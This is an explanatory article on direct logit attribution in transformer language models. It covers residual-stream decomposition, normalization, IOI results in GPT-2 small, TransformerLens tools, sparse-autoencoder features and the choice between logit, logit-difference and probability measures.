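# Direct logit attribution and the gap between direct and total effects

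## How a transformer's output is built from the writes of its components

Direct logit attribution is a method for explaining why a language model predicts one word rather than another. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the internal parts of trained neural networks to work out what they compute. Most language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers and then score every possible next word. Direct logit attribution splits a word's score into numbers, one for each part of the network. Each number is positive if that part raised the score and negative if it lowered it.

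The method takes little compute because it needs only one ordinary run of the model. Interpreting the results is harder because the parts of a transformer also affect each other.

### Tokens, logits and the softmax

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model family from 2019 on which much of this research runs, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position in the text the model outputs one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities for the next token. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

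$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute scale, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) points out. The gap between two logits, which researchers call the logit difference, determines the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. If one token's logit is 2 higher than another's, the first token is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable.

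### Components that read and write

Between the input and the logits, the model keeps a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream. In the largest GPT-2 model, this vector has 1,600 numbers. It starts as the embedding, a learned vector for the token at that position (GPT-2 adds a second vector for the position). Each layer then computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing of its own and is the only way the layers exchange information.

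A standard layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. A head compares the current position with itself and every earlier position, and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to one. It multiplies the stream at each of those positions by a learned matrix, takes the weighted sum of the results, and multiplies that sum by a second learned matrix. It then adds the resulting vector to the stream at the current position. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each adds its own vector independently.

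The second part is the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a long list of values, applies a nonlinear function to each to get the neuron activations, and multiplies these by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. Each neuron therefore adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation on that input.

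A component is any unit that adds a vector to the stream: the embedding, a head, an MLP layer, or a single neuron within an MLP layer. The vector it adds on a given input is its write. A head's write is itself a sum over the positions the head drew information from, so an analyst can ask how much of it came from a particular word.

### Why the final stream is an exact sum

In the most common design, each layer first normalizes a copy of the stream, meaning that it rescales the vector to a standard size, and computes its write from that copy. The stream itself passes on without rescaling. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) sets out the update for layer $l$ in two lines, which in slightly simplified notation are:

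$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{l-1} + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(x_{l-1}))$$

$$x_l = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(x_{\text{mid}}))$$

LN stands for the normalization. Both lines have the form "old stream plus something new". Substituting the first into the second, and then doing the same for every layer down to the first, leaves

$$x_{\text{final}} = e + \sum_h a_h + \sum_l m_l$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $a_h$ is the write of head $h$ and $m_l$ is the write of the MLP layer in layer $l$. Any constant bias vectors count as part of the layer that adds them. Nothing in this step is an approximation. Elhage and colleagues note how unusual that is among neural networks: even ResNets, the closest relatives in wide use, apply nonlinear functions to the stream itself or whenever a layer reads from it.

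The model converts the final stream into logits in two steps. It first normalizes the vector one last time, which in GPT-2 means subtracting the average of its entries, dividing by a measure of their spread, and applying a learned scaling and shift. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector per vocabulary token. A token's logit is the dot product of its vector, called the unembedding direction, with the normalized stream. A dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, so the logit splits into one term per write. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) expresses a token's logit this way, as a sum of attention, MLP and embedding terms. Only the final normalization complicates this split, because its divisor depends on all the writes together.

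Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, used the sum to check their measurements on two models of three to four billion parameters. They recorded every write, added up the contributions to the margin between two candidate answers, and compared the total with the model's actual margin. The mean error was 0.045 nats in one model and 0.048 in the other (a nat is the unit of log-probability with natural logarithms, the same scale as a logit difference). The first model's margin averaged only 0.68 nats on one of their main sets of prompts, so the error isn't negligible. Because the formula is an identity, the error must come from the measurement, and rounding may well be the cause, since they ran the models in 16-bit arithmetic.

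Although the sum is exact, its terms are not independent, because each component computes its write from a stream that already contains the earlier writes. Consider a toy model with made-up numbers, two entries in the stream and no normalization. The embedding starts the stream at (1, 0). A head adds (2, 0), making it (3, 0). An MLP layer reads the first entry and writes half of it into the second, adding (0, 1.5), so the stream ends at (3, 1.5). If the logit is the sum of the two entries, it equals 4.5, of which the embedding contributes 1, the head 2 and the MLP layer 1.5.

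If we delete the head's write and run the rest again, the MLP layer reads 1 instead of 3 and writes (0, 0.5), so the logit is 1.5. The logit fell by 3, although the head's own term was 2. If the MLP layer had written *minus* half of what it read, the head's term would still have been 2, but deleting the head would have lowered the logit by only 1.

### The IOI task

Much of the evidence on direct logit attribution comes from one small grammatical task, called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary". A simple procedure solves the task: list the names so far, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the name that remains.

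The task suits this kind of research because the answer is a single token with one obvious alternative, so the natural measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, and it gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task to study the prompts on which GPT-2 small fails, and *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) examines it in much smaller models without MLP layers, where the final sum contains only embeddings and heads.

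GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so its final sum has 144 head terms, 12 MLP terms and the embedding. Wang and colleagues traced most of the behaviour to 26 heads. Three of these, called name mover heads, put the answer into the output. They are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. At the last position of the sentence, they attend mostly to "Mary" (average weight 0.59) and copy the name they attend to.

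Wang and colleagues tested the copying separately. They took the stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, passed it through a head's matrices as if the head had attended only to that name, and converted the result to logits. For each of the three heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence that the heads copy names, but it doesn't show how they pick the right one. Heads in earlier layers steer the three heads' attention away from "John", so what head 9.9 writes on this sentence depends partly on components whose own terms in the sum may be small.

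### Removing and replacing writes

Checking how a component affects the output requires changing its write and rerunning the rest of the model. Ablation means replacing the write with something uninformative, and researchers use three kinds of replacement.

Zero ablation, the simplest kind, sets the write to zero. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results. They suspected that later components rely on a write's average value as a kind of constant, which zero ablation removes along with the information in the write.

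Mean ablation replaces a component's write with its average write over some set of inputs. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. After this replacement, the write of a head that outputs a name still indicates that a name belongs in that position, but it no longer indicates which one.

Resample ablation replaces the component's write with its write on another input. The replacement is then a vector the component actually produces, whereas an average of its writes may not resemble any of them.

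Activation patching works the same way, except that the researcher deliberately chooses the source. The researcher runs the model on a second prompt, takes an activation from that run, inserts it into the run on the first prompt, and lets everything after it recompute. Gao and Gao build pairs of prompts that match token for token except in one span, so a patch carries over only the effects of that difference. In the IOI sentence, one could change "Mary" to "Anna", patch head 9.9's write from that run into the original run, and measure how far the logit of "Mary" falls.

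### Where the method came from

The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced this field to the idea of reading a transformer's internal vectors through the unembedding matrix, a technique it called the logit lens. The post treated GPT-2's residual stream at intermediate layers as if it were the final one, which produced a full set of logits at every depth. The early layers often gave nonsense and sometimes a crude guess. The guesses then converged on the model's final prediction, often well before the last layer. After the words "model with 175", for instance, one intermediate guess was "million", while the final prediction was a comma (the true next word was "billion").

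A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same function, but the lens would then show meaningless output at every depth except the last. According to the post, the lens works because each layer only adds to what is already there and training favours many small changes over a few big ones, so the stream tends to stay in one coordinate system throughout. The post also warned that the lens shows only some of the information in the stream.

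Elhage and colleagues acknowledged the logit lens but thought it better to study what each head and neuron writes to the residual stream than the stream itself, which is only the sum of those writes. One could project each write separately. They worked with toy models of at most two layers, without MLP layers. For some heads they reported a "logit effect", which is how much the head's output at a position adds to the logit of the token that comes next, and is essentially direct logit attribution under another name.

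Wang and colleagues applied the projection to a real language model. They took the dot product of each name mover's write with the unembedding directions of the two names and compared it with the head's attention. The more a head attended to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. They had first found the name movers by intervention, replacing each head's contribution with its value on sentences with other names, and then used the projection to describe what the heads were doing.

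Later work often uses the projection alone. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) presents direct logit attribution as an extension of the logit lens to single components, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses it to divide a token's logit between two spans of the input.

As in the toy model, a head's write affects the logits both directly, through the unembedding matrix, and indirectly, through everything that later layers compute from it. *Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) expresses this in a single line of algebra. Projecting the write through the unembedding matrix measures only the direct effect, and the indirect effect can raise or lower the logits by a large amount. Gao and Gao describe a group of heads that are the source of the model's answer but write little of it themselves. In GPT-2 small, the three name mover heads write a great deal of the answer,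 but when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%. These results raise the question of when a component's direct effect matches the effect of removing it.

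## Computing direct logit attribution

A component's direct logit attribution (DLA) is the amount its write adds to a token's logit, with the final normalization's divisor held at the value it had on that run. For a component $c$ and a token $t$, the formula is

$$\text{DLA}_c(t) = \frac{w_c \cdot u_t}{s}$$

where $w_c$ is the component's write at the position where the model makes its prediction, $u_t$ is the token's unembedding direction, and $s$ is the divisor. Treating the divisor as a constant (the frozen scale) is a simplification. To split a logit difference instead of a single logit, the analyst replaces $u_t$ with the correct token's unembedding direction minus the wrong token's, and the result then depends on which wrong token the analyst picks.

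### The procedure

1. Run the model once on the prompt. Store every component's write at the predicting position, which is usually the last one, along with the final normalization's divisor.
2. Divide every write by that one stored divisor. Normalizing each write separately would give each its own divisor, and the terms would no longer add up.
3. Take the dot product of each scaled write with the unembedding direction, or with the difference of two.
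4. Add up all the terms, including the embeddings and the biases, and compare the total with the model's actual logit or logit difference.

If the totals differ by more than rounding error, the code has a bug or omits a term. A match shows only that the terms add up correctly, because any set of vectors that sums to the final residual stream would pass the same test.

### A worked example

Consider a second toy model, this time with three entries in the stream and a final normalization that divides the stream by its length. The output direction, correct token minus wrong token, is (1, −1, 0). There are four components:

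| Component | Write | Dot product with (1, −1, 0) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Head A | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2/3 |
| Head B | (−1, 0, 0) | −1 | −1/3 |
| MLP layer | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | (2, 1, 2) | 1 | 1/3 |

The final stream is (2, 1, 2). Its length is $\sqrt{4+1+4} = 3$, so the frozen scale is 3 and the model's logit difference is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. The four attributions also add up to 1/3.

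Head A pushes toward the correct token and head B toward the wrong one. The embedding's attribution is zero because its first two entries cancel in the difference. The MLP layer's is also zero, because it writes only to the third entry, where the output direction is zero. However, this write lengthens the stream, which shrinks the other terms.

### What real normalization adds

GPT-2's normalization, called LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean and applies a learned gain and shift, and its divisor is the standard deviation of the stream's entries. With the divisor frozen, all of these steps are linear or constant, so the logit still splits exactly:

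$$z_t = \sum_c \frac{\gamma \odot (w_c - \bar{w}_c)}{s} \cdot u_t + \beta \cdot u_t$$

Here $\bar{w}_c$ is the mean of the write's entries, $\gamma$ is the gain, $\beta$ is the shift, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The last term belongs to no component. Many newer models use a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries and doesn't subtract the mean. *Logit Prisms* (Nguyễn, 2024) gives the decomposition for this variant and applies it to gemma-2b, a small Google model.

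TransformerLens, a widely used library for this kind of research, can simplify the formula when it loads GPT-2. It can adjust the weights so that every write has mean zero, multiply the gain into the unembedding matrix, and turn the shift into a constant added to each logit. These changes don't affect the model's predictions and leave only the division by $s$, so the short formula at the start of this section applies.

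The constants can matter. In GPT-2 small, the shift alone raises the logit of "John" by 1 relative to "Mary" in every sentence, according to TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial that applies the method to the IOI task. The tutorial uses each sentence twice, with the two names swapping roles, so that this preference cancels in the average.

### Layers and heads

The tutorial runs eight IOI sentences through the model. The logit difference averages 3.552 and ranges from 1.72 to 5.77 across the sentences. Projecting the final residual stream onto the difference between the two names' directions, using the stored LayerNorm scale, also gives an average of 3.552.

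Attention layers account for nearly all of the difference. Layer 9 makes a large contribution in favour of the correct name, while layers 10 and 11 contribute negative amounts. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 account for most of layer 9's contribution, and heads 10.7 and 11.10 for most of the negative amounts. Head 10.7 alone has an attribution of about −1.9, which makes the wrong name about 7 times as likely relative to the correct one. Attributions for individual heads are more informative than layer totals because heads in the same layer can have opposite effects. Layer 10's total is negative, for example, even though the layer includes head 10.0, one of the three name movers, which contributes in favour of the correct name.

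Researchers sometimes have good reason to compute attributions only for whole layers. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on two tasks, copying the first symbol of a string (copy-first) or the last (copy-last). Some models saw mostly copy-last early in training. In these, the second attention layer contributed mostly to correct answers on copy-first, and the second MLP layer mostly to correct answers on copy-last. In models that saw an equal mixture throughout, the second attention layer contributed strongly to both tasks. Ablation results were consistent with the attribution in the first group of models. Replacing the second attention layer's output with its average reduced accuracy to about 2% on copy-first but left it at 99% on copy-last.

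### The calculation in TransformerLens

The TransformerLens reference page for its activation store, *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*, lists functions for different levels of detail. `decompose_resid` returns what the embeddings and layers write to the residual stream, `stack_head_results` returns what each head writes, and `get_full_resid_decomposition` returns what every head and neuron writes, along with the accumulated biases. `apply_ln_to_stack` divides these vectors by the stored LayerNorm scale. `logit_attrs` does the scaling and also takes the dot products with the unembedding direction, either for one token or for a correct token minus an incorrect one. The heads' outputs don't add up to the full output of an attention layer, because the layer also adds an output bias that belongs to no head.

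The page describes keeping track of array indices as the biggest source of bugs, and its own example seems to contain one. The example is meant to find which component of a very small model most favours "road" after "Why did the chicken cross the". It calculates attributions for ten components at all seven positions, finds the index of the largest number in the whole array, and looks up that index in the list of component names. It prints attention layer 3, which is item 5 in the list, counting from zero. But item 5 of the whole array is the first component (the embedding) at the sixth position ("cross"), where the model is predicting the word after "cross", not the one after the final "the". Selecting the last position first would have prevented the mistake.

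All these calculations use a single forward pass (one run of the model), whereas ablation needs a separate run for each component. Ablating every head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small once takes 156 runs. Activation patching needs even more runs when the analyst also wants to know which position matters. The tutorial patches 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers at each of 15 positions, which takes 360 runs. With direct logit attribution, going from layers to heads to neurons requires more arithmetic and memory but no more runs.

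### Splitting a head by source token

A head's write is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so its attribution splits the same way. Let $\hat{x}_p$ be the normalized stream that the head reads at position $p$, $\alpha_p$ the attention weight on that position, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ the head's two learned matrices, called the value and output matrices. Leaving out biases, position $p$ contributes

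$$\frac{\alpha_p \,(W_O W_V \hat{x}_p) \cdot u_t}{s}$$

In the toy model, suppose that (1.8, 0, 0) of head A's write came from "Mary" and (0.2, 0, 0) came from the rest of the sentence. The head's attribution of 2/3 would then split into 0.6 for "Mary" and about 0.07 for the rest.

Nguyễn used this split on the prompt "The capital city of France is". In the layer-level attribution for gemma-2b, the 15th attention layer favoured "Paris" far more than eight other capitals. Most of that support came through one head in the layer, from the position of "France". Nguyễn then divided what the head read at that position into the writes of earlier components, and the embedding of "France" contributed the most. With the attention weight and the scales held fixed, a single matrix maps that embedding to the logits. According to Nguyễn, the same matrix also mapped eight other countries to their capitals.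 This last step goes beyond direct attribution because it follows an embedding through a later head.

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) used the source-token split earlier, under the name "logit attribution", in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. They measured how much each earlier token contributed to a prediction through a head's direct path. They had found that training on heavily repeated text made small models worse at copying names, and they wanted to know whether the copying heads had become less active or other heads were interfering. The attributions gave no clear evidence for either explanation.

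A position in the source-token split isn't the same thing as the word at that position. According to TransformerLens, the residual stream at a full stop may hold a summary of the whole sentence, and a head that attends there may be moving that summary.

The split also takes the attention weights as given, so a word gets no credit for changing where a head attends. In the IOI task, the second "John" makes "Mary" the correct answer. In the tutorial, patching the residual stream at that word in an early layer restored nearly all of the model's preference for the correct name. But the name movers mostly attend to "Mary", so the split assigns their contribution to "Mary".

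### Single neurons

If $v_n$ is the fixed vector that a neuron writes and $a_n$ is its activation, the neuron's attribution is

$$\frac{a_n \,(v_n \cdot u_t)}{s}$$

The dot product in parentheses is the same for every prompt, so an analyst can compute it once per neuron, then multiply it by the activation and divide by the scale for each prompt. This avoids storing a full vector for every neuron, which is practical only for small models or short inputs, according to TransformerLens.

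Computing attributions for individual neurons can reveal activity that a layer's total hides. In the toy model, the MLP layer's write of (0, 0, 2) could be the sum of two neurons' writes, (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 1). The neurons' attributions would be 1/3 and −1/3, which sum to zero for the layer.

When gemma-2b completed "7+2=" with "9", Nguyễn found that the 16th MLP layer contributed much more to "9" than to any other digit. Most of the layer's 16,384 neurons were inactive, and none of the active ones strongly predicted "9" by itself. One neuron separated odd digits from even ones, another favoured "7", another counted against "7", and two had contributions that rose and fell like a sine wave across the digits. Added together, the contributions peaked at "9". Nguyễn didn't remove any of these neurons to see whether the answer changed, so the example shows how the neurons make up the layer's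 direct contribution but not how much the model depends on each one.

### Learned features and their error term

Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to reconstruct a model's internal vectors from a few active features at a time. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) uses them to look for patterns in how models reason, and describes the standard design. An encoder turns the vector into a long list of feature activations, most of them zero. A decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's learned vector and adds the results to a constant bias. Training penalizes the squared reconstruction error and the number of active features.

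When the autoencoder works on a component's write $w$, the write becomes

$$w = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + \varepsilon$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its decoder vector, $b$ is the bias and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Feature $i$ then has an attribution of $z_i (d_i \cdot u_t)/s$, the same form as for a neuron. The bias and the error each need a term of their own, because without them the attributions no longer add up to the logit.

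A small reconstruction error can account for a large share of the attribution. Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs head A's write of (2, 0, 0) as (1.7, 0.2, 0). The error is (0.3, −0.2, 0), which has only about 3% of the squared length of the original write. The reconstruction gets an attribution of 0.5 and the error gets about 0.17, so a quarter of head A's contribution has no interpretable source. The error's share depends on its direction relative to the output direction, and we can't infer much about that from a low average error during training.

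Some researchers train autoencoders on the residual stream at a given layer. The features of these autoencoders decompose the sum of everything written up to that layer, so adding their attributions to those of the earlier heads would count the same writes twice.

A transcoder is a related network that predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Its features also have decoder vectors, and the attribution formula is the same, except that the error is now the layer's actual output minus the transcoder's prediction. Attribution graphs use such features to trace influence between layers and on the model's output.

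### Splitting the output direction

The same idea works on the other side of the dot product. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, leave the stream whole and train a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix. Each token's unembedding direction becomes a shared average vector, plus a weighted sum of features, plus a residual. For the difference between tokens $A$ and $B$ the average cancels, which leaves

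$$u_A - u_B = \sum_i (k_{A,i} - k_{B,i})\, f_i + (r_A - r_B)$$

where $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $k_{A,i}$ is its weight in token $A$'s row, and $r_A$ is that row's residual. Taking the dot product of each piece with the normalized stream gives one signed number per feature, and with the residual included the numbers add up exactly to the logit difference.

In one of their examples, Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 higher than "insect" after the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". The features contribute 20.43 and the residual −0.06, with the largest contributions coming from features related to software defects. Ordinary direct logit attribution couldn't separate the software meaning from the animal one, because both meanings of "bug" share a single unembedding direction. To test the separation on new sentences, He and colleagues picked eight features per meaning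 for each of 20 ambiguous words and used their contributions to guess the intended meaning. Balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over a word's meanings) was 89.9% on this model, compared with 40.8% when they shuffled the training labels.

The reconstruction is less reliable than the first example suggests. Across 8,009 logit differences in six models, the median error before adding the residual was 10.1%, but depending on the model, 19% to 28% of the reconstructed differences had the wrong sign or were off by at least half. He and colleagues also replaced a Gemma 4 model's whole unembedding matrix with its reconstruction. The model's top token stayed the same in only 33% of cases, even though the features captured most of the variance in the matrix's rows. They left the Gemma 4 models out of the comparison of logit differences because those models apply a soft cap, which is nonlinear, to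 the logits after the unembedding. In such a model, direct logit attribution can only split the score before the cap.

The two kinds of splitting combine into a grid with a row for each component and a column for each output feature. If $\hat{w}_c$ is a component's write after the frozen normalization, its contribution through output feature $i$ is $(k_{A,i} - k_{B,i})(\hat{w}_c \cdot f_i)$. He et al. divided each layer's contribution to the difference between "verify" and "assume" among the output features, and they describe this as an initial exploration. The columns depend on the autoencoder. When they trained three autoencoders with different random seeds, each recovered only about three quarters of the related tokens that the other two agreed on. Two autoencoders can also reconstruct the same score while dividing it differently among their features.

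## Choosing what to compare: logits, logit differences and reference activations

An analyst using direct logit attribution has to choose which output quantity to measure, such as the logit of "Mary" or the difference between the "Mary" and "John" logits. They also choose a baseline to compare a component's write with. The formula uses a baseline of zero, but the component's usual write, or its write on a different sentence, would also be reasonable. Either choice can change the size of an attribution, and sometimes its sign.

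### The part of a logit that softmax ignores

Adding the same amount $c$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax by the same factor, $e^c$. A component that does this has an attribution of $c$ for every token but no effect on the prediction, however large $c$ is. Most components add different amounts to different logits. We can split each amount into the average over the vocabulary and the token's deviation from that average, and only the deviations affect the probabilities.

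The table below shows four made-up heads in a model with a four-token vocabulary. The first four number columns show how much each head adds to each logit, and the last three show different attributions for "Mary".

| Head | Mary | John | the | a | Mary minus average | Mary minus John | Mary minus "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
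| R | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| S | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Sum | 7 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The "Mary" column is the raw logit attribution. Head P ranks first in it, although head P doesn't affect the prediction. Every column adds up to its total, so checking the sums wouldn't reveal the problem.

Subtracting the vocabulary average gives the centred logit. It is the dot product of the normalized stream with $u_t - \bar{u}$, where $\bar{u}$ is the average of all the unembedding directions, so it splits into one term per component just as the raw logit does. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) centred the logits of a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model both when computing attributions and when measuring ablations. TransformerLens also centres the logits by default, according to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024),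 so what its users call a raw logit is usually already centred.

The centred logit can be misleading because the average it subtracts gives every token equal weight, however improbable. A component that only lowers the logits of thousands of very improbable tokens gets a positive centred attribution for "Mary", even though it hardly changes the probability of "Mary".

### Choosing a rival token

Subtracting the logit of one chosen rival also removes the shared part. The result is the log odds of the two tokens, because the softmax's denominator cancels from the ratio of their probabilities:

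$$\log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = z_A - z_B$$

In an example from *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, GPT-2 small assigns a probability of 2.2% to "has" and 0.1% to "have" as the next word after "A report about the Impressionists". The ratio is about 22, and its natural logarithm matches the logit difference of 3.1. The logit difference doesn't reflect the fact that almost 98% of the probability is on other words.

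The choice of rival word determines what the attribution explains. The same work uses word pairs from a set of grammar tests. The rival to "herself" is "himself" after "Karla could listen to", which isolates gender, and "themselves" after "Eva approached", which isolates number. A component that helps only with gender or only with number should stand out in just one of these comparisons.

Head Q in the table raises both names by 2, so it adds nothing to the difference between "Mary" and "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give such a head as a reason to prefer the logit difference in the IOI task, because the head may be important but doesn't help choose between the names. If we wanted to know why the model outputs a name rather than "the", head Q would be the biggest contributor in the table. Head S raises "Mary" relative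 to "John" but raises "the" even more, so its attribution is +1 when the rival is "John" and −2 when it is "the". Both numbers are correct, so calling head S "positive" or "negative" makes sense only if we name the rival.

A logit difference can also grow because the right answer's logit rises or because the wrong answer's logit falls, and the difference alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Half of head R's attribution of 2 comes from raising "Mary" and half from lowering "John". Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend looking at the two logits separately as well as at the difference.

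### Comparing a token with a set

Some tasks have several natural wrong answers to compare with the correct one. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions with the letter A, B, C or D. They subtracted the average logit of the four letters from the logit of the correct one. The correct letter is part of that average, so the result is three quarters of the gap between its logit and the average logit of the other three. Both measures rank components in the same order.

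Lieberum and colleagues also considered subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary. The two options are related by an identity, in which $\bar{z}_{ABCD}$ is the average over the letters and $\bar{z}$ the average over the vocabulary:

$$z_t - \bar{z} = (z_t - \bar{z}_{ABCD}) + (\bar{z}_{ABCD} - \bar{z})$$

The first bracket is about which letter is correct, and the second is about whether to answer with a letter at all. Subtracting the vocabulary average therefore picks up components that only separate the letters from other tokens, which subtracting the letter average would miss. Lieberum and colleagues used the letter average because they wanted to know how the model finds the right letter, but they thought a full investigation would need both.

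An analyst can compare two sets of tokens, such as singular and plural verbs, in the same way, by subtracting one set's average logit from the other's. This difference still splits exactly into one term per component. It isn't the log odds of one set against the other, though, because those depend on each set's total probability, and the logarithm of a sum doesn't split that way.

### Log probability and probability

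The log probability of a token is

$$\log p(t) = z_t - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

The log probability removes the shared part and weights every rival token by its probability. Its serious drawback for direct logit attribution is that the second term depends on all the writes together and isn't linear in them. In the table's model, "Mary" has a probability of about 70%. Subtracting head R's row from the logits lowers the log probability of "Mary" by 0.52, and subtracting head S's row raises it by 0.15. Adding these changes predicts a fall of 0.37 when both rows are subtracted, but the actual fall is 0.46. No fixed set of numbers, one per head, can correctly predict the change for every combination of heads.

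Log probability also saturates. If a token already has a probability of 99%, adding 2 to its logit raises its log probability by less than 0.01. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the plain probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started.

These problems matter when researchers check attributions by intervening, because they must choose how to measure the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda plot several measures for one patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The answer's rank jumps around layer 15. Its probability jumps around layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly, and the log probability levels off after that. Readers could draw different conclusions about which layers matter depending on which curve they saw. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking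 for?* (2023) also argues for measures based on the logit difference over counting how many predictions an intervention flips.

Zhang and Nanda found that probability can miss components. They changed the second "John" in IOI sentences to "Mary", which makes "John" the correct answer, and restored one head's output at a time from the original sentence. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. In the original sentence, heads 10.7 and 11.10 push against the correct name, "Mary", so restoring them should lower its probability. But that probability averaged only 3% in the altered sentences, which left it little room to fall. Head 11.10 lowered it by 2.2 percentage points, short of the roughly 2.7 needed for detection. The logit difference, which has no lower limit, detected both heads. When they instead replaced all the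 names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.05%. Probability then detected neither head, but the logit difference still detected both.

The measure also affected where GPT-2 XL seemed to recall facts. Zhang and Nanda swapped the subject of a factual prompt for another and restored the outputs of MLP layers, five layers at a time. The last subject token had 4.33 times as much total effect as the middle subject tokens when they measured probability, but 1.22 times as much when they measured logit difference. The probability results therefore support the earlier proposal that models process facts at the last subject token much more strongly than the logit difference results do.

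Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference and advise against probability, but the logit difference can also mislead. On an altered prompt, the model usually gives the wrong answer a high probability. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, any patch that simply damages the model and makes its output more uniform will then lower the wrong answer's logit most. The logit difference rises, as if the patch had restored the right behaviour. Log probability is less prone to this, since such damage doesn't make the right answer likely. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several measures, which takes little extra computation once the model has run. When the measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

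### Raw logits and margins after an ablation

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, made a larger-scale comparison of raw logits and a logit difference. Oskin ranked neurons and individual channels of attention heads by their attribution, removed the top $k$ at the predicting position, and measured how far the target token's raw logit and its margin fell. The margin is the target's logit minus that of its strongest competitor. Anything that shifts all logits equally cancels from the margin, and the model's prediction changes when the margin reaches zero.

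| Model | Disagreement on direction, median $k$ | Disagreement on direction, worst $k$ | Times the median raw drop shrank as $k$ grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 39% | 45% | 4 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 30% | 40% | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5% | 17% | 0 |

At the median $k$, the two measures disagreed in 39% of cases for GPT-2 about whether the removal had hurt or helped the prediction. In two of the models, removing more components sometimes appeared to do less damage when measured by the raw logit, but never when measured by the margin. Oskin reports these figures in a single-author preprint for only three of the study's twelve outside models, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is. In a GPT-2-sized model that Oskin trained, the measures disagreed in only 3% of cases at the median $k$.

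Oskin's explanation is that removing components shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and inflates every logit. But this multiplies the logits, which resembles a shared shift only if they already have a large value in common. GPT-2's probably do, since Oskin gives its target logit as −77.8. Suppose the target's logit is −78, the next highest is −80, and the divisor falls by 10%. Ignoring constants, the logits become about −86.7 and −88.9. The target's raw logit has fallen by 8.7, while its lead has grown only from 2 to 2.2.

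There is probably a second cause. If the removed components had been lowering every logit by a similar amount, removing them would raise every logit, including the target's. That would explain another of Oskin's results on GPT-2. Removing components that supported the answer changed its raw logit in the opposite direction to the one their attributions predicted.

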